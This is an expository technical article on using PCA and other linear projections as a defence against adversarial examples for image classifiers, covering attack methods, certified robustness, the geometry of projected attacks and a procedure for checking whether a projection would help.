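# Linear dimensionality reduction as a defence against adversarial examples

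## Small attacks on classifiers and the idea of projecting the input first

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a run of sensor readings, to one of a fixed list of classes. It scores each class using a rule fitted to labelled training examples, then returns the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. One of the simpler defences is linear dimensionality reduction, which puts a fixed linear map, called the projection, in front of the classifier. The projection reduces every input to fewer dimensions, removing any part of an attacker's change that lies in the discarded directions. The usual map comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of data varies most.

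*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave the first account of adversarial examples in deep neural networks, which are classifiers built from a stack of layers, each a linear map followed by a simple non-linear function. Some of its experiments used MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Each digit is a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, represented by 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of 0.065 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about fifteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size, and defences that remove some directions from the input are based on this observation.

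To compare attacks, one has to fix how large a change still counts as slight. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the common measures. For a change $\delta$ to an input with $D$ features, the two that matter here are

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D} \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, while an ℓ∞ budget limits the largest change to any one feature and lets the attacker alter all of them. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. On MNIST, an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows an attacker to turn one black pixel white or to shift all 784 pixels by about 0.036. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows a shift of 0.1 in every pixel, which has ℓ2 length 2.8. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey image, so no classifier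 can do better than guessing.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a reason why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. If a linear classifier's score is $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixels, then a change $\delta$ to the image adds $w^\top\delta$ to the score. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ (an ℓ∞ budget) increases the score most by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, which adds $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. This sum grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit per pixel stays fixed. With 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each pixel adds 0.005 on average, for a total of 3.9. On the task of telling 3s from 7s, the attack raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

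Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, because they behave almost linearly near any given input. Many networks are exactly linear within each of a large number of small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an input to its adversarial version crosses many of these regions, more than a path in a random direction does, and treats the linear explanation as refuted. But Carlini and Wagner had earlier found that the score of the attacker's chosen class rises nearly in a straight line along such a path, with correlations above 0.9. Both findings can be true if neighbouring regions have similar slopes. The linear explanation is probably a fair guide to why attacks work, though too approximate to support exact claims about networks.

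### What the attacker knows, and four attacks

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including any projection. In a transfer attack, an attacker without that access builds a substitute model, attacks it and submits the resulting examples to the real target. Szegedy and colleagues measured how well this works between MNIST models. Examples made on a network with two layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a network with layers of 100 units, while examples made on the smaller network caused 6.6% errors on the larger one. Examples made on a crude linear classifier caused 48.1% errors on the smaller network, but they needed changes about twice as large. A query-only attacker has no substitute and learns by sending inputs to the target and reading either the scores for all classes or, in the harder version, just the winning class.

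Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right class, and its gradient records, pixel by pixel, how fast it would grow if that pixel rose a little. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the most damaging change the ℓ∞ budget permits. For a neural network it only approximates the most damaging change, but it takes little compute, and at $\varepsilon = 0.25$ it made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of images.

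Projected gradient descent repeats the step. The version in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from a random point within the budget. It moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ along the sign of the gradient, pulls any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back within that limit, and recomputes the gradient at the new point. ("Projected" refers to pulling the pixels back, not to the projection used in the defence.) The attacker runs this from several random starts and keeps the result that is worst for the classifier. The group tried 100,000 starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

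Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Instead of doing the most damage within a budget, their ℓ2 attack looks for the shortest change that makes the classifier return a chosen wrong class $t$. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the score of class $i$. The second term falls to zero once $t$ has caught up with every rival. The weight $c$ sets how much success counts against length, and a binary search finds a small value that still succeeds. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 without clipping. The attack is slow: in one comparison the pair ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of $c$. In return it yields a distance for each input, and from those distances one can read off the accuracy at any ℓ2 budget.

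*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that needs no gradient. Its ℓ∞ version begins with vertical stripes of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ across the image. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts all the pixels in it to one end of their allowed range, and queries the classifier's scores. It keeps the change only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. Such an attack is useful even to someone with full access to the classifier, because some defences spoil the gradient without making the classifier harder to fool. Gradient attacks then fail and give a false impression of safety, but random search is unaffected.

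### PCA on a handwritten digit

PCA starts from the covariance matrix of the training data. For $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with mean $\bar{x}$ this is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(x_k - \bar{x})(x_k - \bar{x})^\top,$$

a 784 × 784 table for MNIST, in which each entry measures how two pixels vary together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the data along component $i$. Order them from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, make the top $r$ eigenvectors the rows of a matrix $W$, and set $b = -W\bar{x}$. The projected input is then $Wx + b$, a list of $r$ numbers, and the share of variance kept is

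$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D}.$$

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, derive the same $W$ whether they maximise the variance kept or minimise the error in rebuilding the inputs from their projections. The two aims are equivalent because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length of a centred input is the sum of the squared lengths of its kept and lost parts, so keeping more means losing less.

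To project an image of a 5, we write its pixels as a list of 784 numbers, subtract the average digit, and multiply the result by each row of $W$. Each row can be reshaped into a 28 × 28 image called an "eigen-digit", and the projected numbers specify how much of each eigen-digit to add to the average to rebuild the 5. *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (Gupta, 2026) applied this method to 5,000 MNIST images. The first component tracked the overall thickness of the strokes. With two components, the rebuilt 5 looked like an 8 or a 3, and with fifty it kept nearly all the visible detail.

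In Gupta's sample, ten components held about half the variance and fifty held over 80%. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) reports that roughly 100 components hold 90%, and the researchers who proposed the PCA defence needed 331 to reach 99%. The other 453 of the 784 directions therefore share the last 1%. Some of them have no variance, since *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images.

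Those 65 pixels are the clearest case for projecting the input first. Ordinary gradient training never updates a weight attached to a pixel that is always zero, so without some penalty on large weights, the weight stays at its random starting value. An attacker can then change the scores by putting ink there. Projecting onto the PCA components with non-zero variance prevents this, because those components give such a pixel no weight. It is much less clear whether the same reasoning applies to directions with a little variance, because PCA doesn't use the labels. It ranks directions by how much the images differ along them, and a small difference can still be the one that separates a 4 from a 9.

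### Putting the projection in front of a classifier

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, write the defended classifier as

$$h(x) = C(Wx + b),$$

where $C$, the head, is whatever classifier receives the projected input. They use it both with PCA and with sparse PCA, a variant in which each component draws on only a few pixels. The training procedure goes back to Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, the work that established PCA as a defence. Fit $W$ and $b$ to the training inputs. Transform all the training inputs with them. Train the head from scratch on the transformed data, leaving $W$ and $b$ fixed. From then on, send every new input through the same $W$ and $b$ before it reaches the head. If the head expects an image,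 one can rebuild a 784-pixel picture from the $r$ numbers and pass that on instead; the information is the same.

Any change $\delta$ splits into a part in the kept subspace, which $W$ passes on to the head, and a part in the discarded subspace, which $W$ sets to zero. An attacker who does not know about the projection wastes the second part. Bhagoji and colleagues test this case separately, with an attacker who knows the training data and the original classifier but not the defence. A white-box attacker wastes much less, because the gradient of the defended classifier with respect to the input is $W^\top$ times the gradient of the head and so lies entirely in the kept subspace. Computing it takes one extra matrix multiplication. The projection also does not reduce the number of pixels the attacker can change, which is still 784, and each of the $r$ projected numbers may depend on hundreds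 of them.

The defence can work against someone who knows about it only if attacks on ordinary classifiers owe much of their success to directions that carry little information, so that an attacker confined to the remaining directions needs a noticeably larger change. Bhagoji and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 5 along one component and 0.1 along another. For the second component to influence a linear score as much as the first, its weight must be fifty times as large. An attacker's change along the second component then moves the score fifty times as far as a change of the same size along the first. Deleting the second component therefore considerably reduces the attacker's influence on the score, while the classifier loses only a little information.

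Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit linear step seems to add nothing, because the first layer of a neural network already multiplies the input by a matrix. An ordinary network could fold $W$ into that layer and compute anything the defended classifier can. They answer that ordinary training optimizes accuracy on unchanged inputs and does not specifically favour such a layer, while fixing $W$ in advance rules out first layers that lack the projection. This argument is logically sound, but it makes the projection a restriction on what training can learn, much like a penalty on large weights, and such a restriction may help a great deal or hardly at all. Only measurement can show how much it helps, and the claim about low-information directions must be tested the same way.

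### Proved and measured robustness

A classifier's robustness can be reported as robust accuracy or as a certified radius. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack at a stated budget, and it depends on which attacks the tester ran. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a certificate as a proof that $f(x + \delta) = f(x)$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$. The certified radius at $x$ is the largest $\varepsilon$ for which the proof holds. No attack within that radius can change the prediction, including attacks not yet invented.

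As Carlini and Wagner point out, proofs give a lower bound on robustness and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images correctly. At a given perturbation budget, an attack fools it on 400 of them, and a certificate proves that 350 others are robust at the same budget. The true number of robust images is then between 350 and 600, because the status of the remaining 250 is unknown. A better attack or proof would narrow this range.

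Upper bounds on robustness can be far too high. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs, had cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every image against distilled networks, which showed that the networks had never been robust and that the earlier attacks had been too weak to reveal this.

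Certificates have limits. For neural networks, the certified radius is often far smaller than the smallest distance at which any known attack succeeds. A certificate also covers only perturbations measured in its specified norm, and it guarantees that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that the answer is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every digit "3" has an unlimited certified radius but is correct on only about one digit in ten.

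## Checking whether attacks use the directions a projection removes

Whether attacks use the directions a projection removes depends on the data and the classifier. One can check this on an undefended model before building the defence. The answer differs between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, so this section starts with the geometry.

### What the projection does to the shortest attack

Take a classifier $f$ that someone has already trained on full inputs, and assume for simplicity that the data have mean zero. Let $P = W^\top W$ be the matrix that replaces an input with its part in the kept subspace, still written as $D$ numbers. The defended model is $g(x) = f(Px)$. A change $\delta$ reaches $f$ only as $P\delta$, which by Pythagoras' theorem is never longer than $\delta$. An attacker looking for the shortest change therefore puts nothing into the discarded subspace, and the shortest successful attack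 has length

$$\min\{\|u\|_2 : Pu = u,\; f(Px+u)\neq f(Px)\}.$$

An attacker facing $f$ alone at the same point $Px$ could choose $u$ from all directions. The projection restricts this choice, so the shortest successful change is at least as long as it would be against $f$ alone. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection therefore never makes the point $Px$ easier to attack.

This result is weaker than it seems, because the undefended classifier receives $x$, not $Px$, and $x$ may lie farther from the class boundary. More seriously, the usual defence trains a new head on the projected data. The new boundary can pass closer to $Px$ than the old one did, and then we can conclude nothing from the inequality.

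For a linear score $w^\top x + b$, the shortest attack at $Px$ has length $|w^\top Px + b|/\|w\|_2$ without the projection and $|w^\top Px + b|/\|Pw\|_2$ with it. If the discarded subspace holds a share $s$ of the squared length of $w$, the projection lengthens the attack by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-s}$. A share of one half gives a factor of only 1.4, three quarters gives 2, and a tenfold gain requires 99%. The baseline for comparison is a weight vector pointing in a random direction, which has, on average, a share $(D-r)/D$ in the discarded subspace. Keeping 331 of MNIST's 784 dimensions would therefore lengthen attacks by a factor of about 1.5 even if variance had nothing to do with vulnerability.

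Under an ℓ∞ budget, a projection can increase the largest change to any pixel. Suppose the projection keeps only the direction of the unit vector $v$, which has one entry of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and 784 equal entries of about 0.025. If the attacker shifts all 785 pixels by $\varepsilon$, the input moves $20.5\varepsilon$ along $v$, mostly because of the combined effect of the small entries. After the projection the change is $20.5\varepsilon\,v$, and its largest entry is $20.5\varepsilon/\sqrt{2} = 14.5\varepsilon$. If the head depends mainly on that one pixel, it receives a change of 14.5 times the budget, whereas an undefended classifier would receive $\varepsilon$. The projection still reduces the Euclidean length of the change from $28.0\varepsilon$ to $20.5\varepsilon$, so a gain under an ℓ2 budget does not guarantee one under an ℓ∞ budget. This example is almost the worst that 785 pixels allow,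 and principal components of real images are rarely so uneven.

### Why a classifier may depend on low-variance directions

The case for PCA in particular rests on Bhagoji and colleagues' argument that a low-variance component needs a large weight to influence a linear score. For components to have equal influence, the weight on component $i$ must be proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the component's variance. The shortest ℓ2 attack on a linear classifier is a multiple of the weight vector $w$, so it moves the input farthest along the components with the largest weights.

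They looked for this pattern in a linear classifier for MNIST. Many of the components with very low variance had large weights, and weights tended to fall as variance rose. The first component was an exception, with both the most variance and the largest weight, because it lies close to the line joining the class means. When they trained the classifier on projected data instead, the relation between variance and weight mostly disappeared.

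PCA can discard a feature that separates the classes better than the one it keeps. Suppose there are two equally common classes and two features, which are normally distributed and independent within each class. Feature A has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Feature B has class means of +0.01 and −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.002 within each class. B accounts for less than 0.01% of the total variance, so any ordinary PCA cut-off discards it. Yet B separates the classes better, because its class means are five standard deviations from their midpoint, while A's are only two.

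The most accurate linear classifier divides each mean by the variance within the class, which gives A a weight of 4 and B a weight of 2,500. At a class mean, the score is 4 + 25 = 29, and the shortest attack has length 29/2,500 = 0.0116. Without B, the attacker has to move A from 1 to 0, which is 86 times as far.

| ℓ2 budget | Accuracy with A and B | Accuracy with A alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9999% | 97.7% |
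| 0.005 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| 0.01 | 77% | 97.6% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 96.4% |

Discarding B helps only when the attack budget exceeds about 0.007. Below that, the classifier that uses B does better even under attack. The case for discarding B is stronger when B is a poor feature. If its standard deviation is 0.01 instead of 0.002, using B raises accuracy only from 97.7% to 98.7% but still shortens the typical attack from 1 to 0.05. If B carries no information about the class, the best classifier gives it no weight, so discarding it changes nothing.

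So the argument requires low-variance features that are useful to the classifier but not essential. Nothing guarantees this. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) constructs a case where one feature is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and all the others are noise with a standard deviation of 10. PCA orders components by variance, so it puts the noise first and the only useful feature last. If a projection removes the last component, the head can do no better than chance.

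*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) suggests why networks might come to depend on features like B. When the classes overlap in the high-variance features, a network needs low-variance ones to separate them. For example, wing size mostly distinguishes birds from insects, but some insects have larger wings than a hummingbird, and in those cases the beak identifies the bird. According to the paper, gradient descent learns so slowly along low-variance directions that training usually stops before the boundary has settled midway between the classes, which leaves some inputs closer to it than necessary.

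### The projection as a change of penalty

The objection that a network's first layer could learn the projection by itself has an exact answer for one kind of classifier. A support vector machine is a linear classifier whose training minimises

$$\tfrac12\|w\|_2^2 + \sum_i \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_i(w^\top x_i + b)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is +1 or −1 according to the class. The first term penalises large weights, and the second penalises examples that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it. Bhagoji and colleagues ask what happens if one trains on $Bx_i$ instead, for some invertible matrix $B$. Training then picks weights $u$ for the transformed inputs, which act on the original inputs as $w = B^\top u$. Substituting for $u$ leaves the second term unchanged and turns the first into

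$$\tfrac12\, w^\top (B^\top B)^{-1} w.$$

If $B$ multiplies component $i$ by a factor $b_i$, this penalty equals $\tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2/b_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight on that component. Shrinking a component to a tenth of its size multiplies the penalty on any given weight by a hundred. Shrinking it to zero makes the penalty on any nonzero weight infinite, which gives the PCA projection. The undefended machine learns a different classifier because its training penalises weight equally in every direction.

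Bhagoji and colleagues note that, for a fixed set of examples, training with a suitable $B$ can produce almost any classifier that does better than chance, so $B$ must be chosen in a principled way. The derivation also covers only linear classifiers. For neural networks, they say the same intuition does not apply to the usual penalties on weights, and they rely on measured distances to the decision boundary instead.

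### Networks trained on data that lie in a subspace

For neural networks there is a theorem about a related case, where the data have no variance at all in some directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study the network

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(w_i^\top x,\, 0),$$

whose sign gives the class. The data lie exactly in a linear subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions unused. The first-layer weights $w_i$ start as random numbers with variance $1/d$, the usual choice, and gradient descent trains them on the logistic loss. The output weights $u_i$ stay fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. Under these assumptions, at any point $x_0$ of the data subspace where $k$ of the $m$ units are active, the part of the gradient of $N$ orthogonal to that subspace has length at least

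$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$.

The proof generalises what happens at MNIST's always-black pixels. Each training step adds a combination of training inputs to $w_i$, so the part of $w_i$ outside the data subspace keeps its random starting value. For an input with half the units active and 453 of 784 dimensions unused, the bound is 0.38. The bound does not depend on the number of training examples or the length of training.

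A large gradient does not by itself prove that a short attack exists, because the gradient may change along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs a change orthogonal to the data that flips the sign of $N(x_0)$, with length at most $8\sqrt2\,|N(x_0)|\,(m/k')\sqrt{d/\ell}$, where $k'$ counts the active units that push towards the other class. The same direction, up to sign, works for every input. But the theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. With 784 pixels, no network with more than three hidden units meets that condition, however few dimensions the data occupy. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a limitation of their proof technique, which is plausible. As it stands, the theorem covers only very narrow networks with very high-dimensional inputs.

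They propose two remedies other than projection. One is to start the first layer from smaller random weights, which reduces the orthogonal gradient in proportion. The other is a penalty on the squared weights. With step size $\eta$ and penalty strength $\lambda$, the penalty multiplies the untrained parts of the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step, so they decay towards zero. In one experiment they projected MNIST onto 32 components, trained a three-layer network on it and attacked 200 random points. Smaller starting weights lengthened both the unrestricted attacks and those orthogonal to the data, but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions.

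When data lie exactly in a subspace, projecting onto it therefore removes this weakness completely without reducing accuracy. A penalty on the weights does the same and takes little compute. The proof does not cover directions with small but non-zero variance, because training does adjust the weights along them.

For data on a curved surface, Anders and colleagues proved in 2020 that a classifier's values on the surface place almost no constraint on its gradients pointing away from the surface. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates the theorem but cautions that a network's limited capacity, the training procedure and any explicit penalties constrain those gradients in practice. Its experiments found the gradients highly informative rather than arbitrary. The theorem shows that networks with wild off-surface behaviour exist, but does not establish whether training produces them.

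### Where attacks on image networks lie

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, tested attacks that used only the discarded directions. They used CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, in ten classes) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They confined projected gradient descent to the components left over after accounting for 99% of the variance on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN. The confined attack did far better than random noise of the same size, but it needed an ℓ∞ bound about four times as large to match the success rate of an unrestricted attack.

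They present this as evidence of a weakness that projecting removes, and the weakness is real: people could still recognise the altered images easily. But the factor of four also suggests that the discarded subspace is not where most of the danger lies. For a linear score, the lengths of the shortest ℓ2 attacks satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_{\text{all}}^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{kept}}^2} + \frac{1}{d_{\text{discarded}}^2},$$

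where the subscripts name the directions open to the attacker. If $d_{\text{discarded}}$ is four times $d_{\text{all}}$, then $d_{\text{kept}}$ is only 1.03 times $d_{\text{all}}$, so removing the discarded subspace would lengthen the shortest attack by 3%. This is a rough translation, because Pfrommer and colleagues measured an ℓ∞ budget on a non-linear network. They had also trained that network on noisy images, which probably made it less sensitive to low-variance directions than an ordinary one.

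Experiments with image frequencies instead confine the attacker to roughly what PCA keeps. The discrete cosine transform expresses an image as a sum of waves, and in natural photographs the low-frequency waves carry most of the content. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricted the Carlini–Wagner attack to the lowest frequencies and targeted a network for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

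When the attack was restricted to 2,352 low-frequency dimensions out of 150,528, or one in 64, it still succeeded on every image. The mean squared change was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction, which makes the change about 1.6 times as long. If the network were equally sensitive in all directions, the change would have needed to be eight times as long, so the network is disproportionately sensitive to low-frequency changes. With fewer dimensions the attack succeeded less often, on 95.5% of images with 588 dimensions and 56% with 147.

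*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) compared attacks restricted to low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequency bands of equal size. The low-frequency attacks were always the most effective. They were weaker than unrestricted attacks against an undefended network, but stronger against the leading defences from a 2017 competition. Those defended networks were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency attacks as undefended ones, and the competitors' preprocessing steps added almost no protection. This is a discouraging precedent for dimensionality reduction, which also filters the input. However, the low-frequency changes were visible at the competition's budget of 16/255 per pixel, and the effect did not appear on CIFAR-10, whose 32 × 32 images contain few distinct frequencies.

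The frequencies that attacks exploit seem to depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured how well attacks succeed at one frequency at a time. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies, while networks for ImageNet and a reduced version of it were most vulnerable at low to middle frequencies. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon, and that the popular belief that they are high-frequency comes from too many experiments with CIFAR-10. Testing a projection on CIFAR-10 alone could well overstate how much it would help with larger photographs.

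Frequencies only approximate principal components. Mouton measured attacks along the components themselves. For each of twelve networks, the study computed the shortest ℓ2 attacks on 10,000 images and summed the absolute change along each component. The components that hold the first 70% of the variance accounted for less than about 1% of the total change. The middle components, which hold the next 29%, had the most change per component. The lowest components, which hold the last 1%, each changed little but together accounted for between 40% and 80% of the total.

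The last figure is not strong support for discarding the lowest components, because that group contains most of the components. On CIFAR-10, by Pfrommer and colleagues' count, 620 components hold 99% of the variance, which leaves 2,452 of the 3,072, or 80%, in the lowest group. An attack spread evenly over all directions would put 80% of its total there, so the lowest components receive no more than an even share, and often less. Adding up absolute sizes also gives many small changes more weight than adding up squares would. Suppose the lowest 2,452 components and the other 620 each received half of Mouton's total, spread evenly within each group. The lowest would then hold only 20% of the squared length, and discarding them would make the attack needed to change a linear score 12% longer.

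Attacks concentrate in a few directions, but low variance may not be what distinguishes those directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) looks for the directions to which a network responds most strongly. In a 784-dimensional input space, it finds a seven-dimensional subspace that accounts for much of the effect of small ℓ2 attacks. Removing the part of an attack that lies in this subspace eliminates about two thirds of its effect, while doing the same with a random seven-dimensional subspace changes almost nothing.

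*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also explains adversarial examples through the model rather than the data. It focuses on the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class. Across a wide range of published networks, the squared distance from a random image to this set fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets towards zero as the dimension rose. If this account is right, a PCA projection helps only to the extent that the head trained on its output forms smaller class regions within the kept subspace. Fitting the projection to the data does not ensure that.

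### Detectors based on principal components

The belief that attacks use low-variance directions comes largely from work on detecting attacks. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, projected each image onto the principal components and divided each coordinate by the square root of its component's variance. Attacked images had unusually large values along the late, low-variance components, and the spread of those values alone was enough to detect them. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) found the same pattern in 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. The two sets looked alike along the major components but clearly different along the least significant ones.

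An attack can be easiest to detect in the late components even when its changes there do nothing to fool the classifier, so results like these do not show that the attack works through those components. Suppose an attack adds an independent change with standard deviation 0.01 along every component. The spread barely changes where the data have a standard deviation of 5, but grows about tenfold where they have one of 0.001. The 2022 paper's own derivation also assumes a change that is independent of the data, and shows that detection gets easier as a component's variance gets smaller.

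On MNIST the signal came from the border of the image. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the detector's success there and traced it to the last 74 components, which consist almost entirely of border pixels. These pixels are black in nearly every digit, so the components hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. Attacks slightly brightened the border, and the detector responded to that change. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. Their attacks were very small. Elsewhere in the same study, the average change that fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network had length 0.169, or about 0.003 per colour value, which is less than one of the 255 steps in which a digital image stores brightness. Cruder attacks may well leave more of a trace. Carlini and Wagner also confined their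 attacks to the leading components, and the changes then escaped the detector while still fooling the network.

A different method applies PCA to one image at a time. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) treat each row of pixels in a photograph as a data point. They rebuild the photograph from fewer and fewer components until the network's answer changes, then record the number of components and the probability of the predicted class at that point. A simple classifier trained on these two numbers distinguished attacked from clean ImageNet photographs with 93.36% accuracy on average, even for attacks and networks absent from its training data. Each combination of attack and network contributed only 100 attacked images.

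Gupte, Banburski and Poggio (2022), in *PCA as a defense against some adversaries*, repeated the experiment with more attacks and called the earlier results "highly optimistic". A linear detector was 99% accurate on the Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 64% to 81% accurate on the fast gradient sign method, depending on the budget, and 58.5% accurate on one setting of projected gradient descent, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They attribute the difference to where the attacks stop. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change, so it stops just past the decision boundary, where the right class is still a close second. Taking the network's second choice restored the correct label in 96.4% of cases, and removing a few components is enough to move such an image back across the boundary. The method seems to detect closeness to the boundary, which an attacker can avoid by changing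 the image a little more. Gupte and colleagues suspect that an attacker who knew of the method could get round it.

### Running the check on one's own data

The check starts with an undefended classifier, a PCA of its training set and about a thousand test inputs that the classifier gets right. The components fall into three groups: those the projection would keep, those with some variance that it would discard, and those with no variance at all. The last group needs separate treatment because of cases like the MNIST border.

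Run an attack that seeks the shortest ℓ2 change on each input, and divide each change $\delta_k$ by its length so that the hardest inputs do not dominate. With $v_i$ the $i$-th component and $n$ inputs, the share of the attack's energy along component $i$ is

$$e_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left(\frac{v_i^\top \delta_k}{\|\delta_k\|_2}\right)^2.$$

The shares add up to 1. The baseline for each group's total is its share of the $D$ dimensions, not its share of the variance. An ℓ∞ attack is unsuitable for this step because taking the sign of the gradient moves every pixel by the same amount, which spreads energy into directions where the gradient had only a small component. Maiya and colleagues point out the same effect in their frequency experiments.

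The energy shares describe the attack that the search found, but they don't show what an attacker would do without those directions. To test this, an evaluator can attack the same inputs again, once multiplying both the gradient and the accumulated change by $P$ at every step, and once multiplying them by $I - P$, which keeps only the discarded part. This takes more care under an ℓ∞ budget, because clipping a change to the budget usually pushes it out of the subspace, and projecting it back can break the budget again. Pfrommer and colleagues had to devise a special procedure for this.

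The three median lengths should roughly satisfy the earlier formula for $d_{\text{all}}$, $d_{\text{kept}}$ and $d_{\text{discarded}}$. If they are far off, the network is too nonlinear for energy shares to be a guide, and the lengths are more reliable. Decisions should rest on the ratio $d_{\text{kept}}/d_{\text{all}}$, which estimates the projection's benefit before any retraining. The test should measure both lengths from the projected inputs $Px$, since the defended model works on those, and record how many of them the classifier already gets wrong.

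To help interpret the ratio, the attack can also be confined to a random subspace of the same dimension. A roughly linear classifier should then give a ratio near $\sqrt{D/r}$, which is 2.2 for CIFAR-10 with 620 components. A PCA ratio of 1.1 would mean that attacks rely disproportionately on the kept directions and lose little when the others are removed. A ratio above 2.2 would mean that they rely disproportionately on the low-variance directions. The comparison should also be repeated with the zero-variance components excluded from the start. If the gain vanishes, cropping the image or penalising large weights would achieve as much as PCA. The defence could still work if the ratio is low, because retraining moves the decision boundary. Any gain would then have to come from what the new head learns, and measuring it requires an attack on the finished model.

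## Choosing the projection and the number of dimensions

Designing the defence means choosing a family of linear maps, usually PCA, and then the number of dimensions $r$ to keep. The alternatives to PCA differ in the data and computation they need and in the heads that can follow them. In the table, the columns of $U$ are all $D$ principal components, $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of their variances, and computation is measured by the rough number of multiplications for each new input.

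| Projection | What the head receives | Data needed | Cost | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, coordinates | $W(x-\bar x)$ | training inputs | $rD$ | linear or fully connected |
| PCA, mapped back | $W^\top W(x-\bar x)+\bar x$ | training inputs | $2rD$ | any |
| Anti-whitening | $\Lambda^{c/2}U^\top(x-\bar x)$ | training inputs | $D^2$ | linear or fully connected |
| Sparse PCA | $Wx+b$, with most of $W$ zero | training inputs | non-zero entries of $W$ | linear or fully connected |
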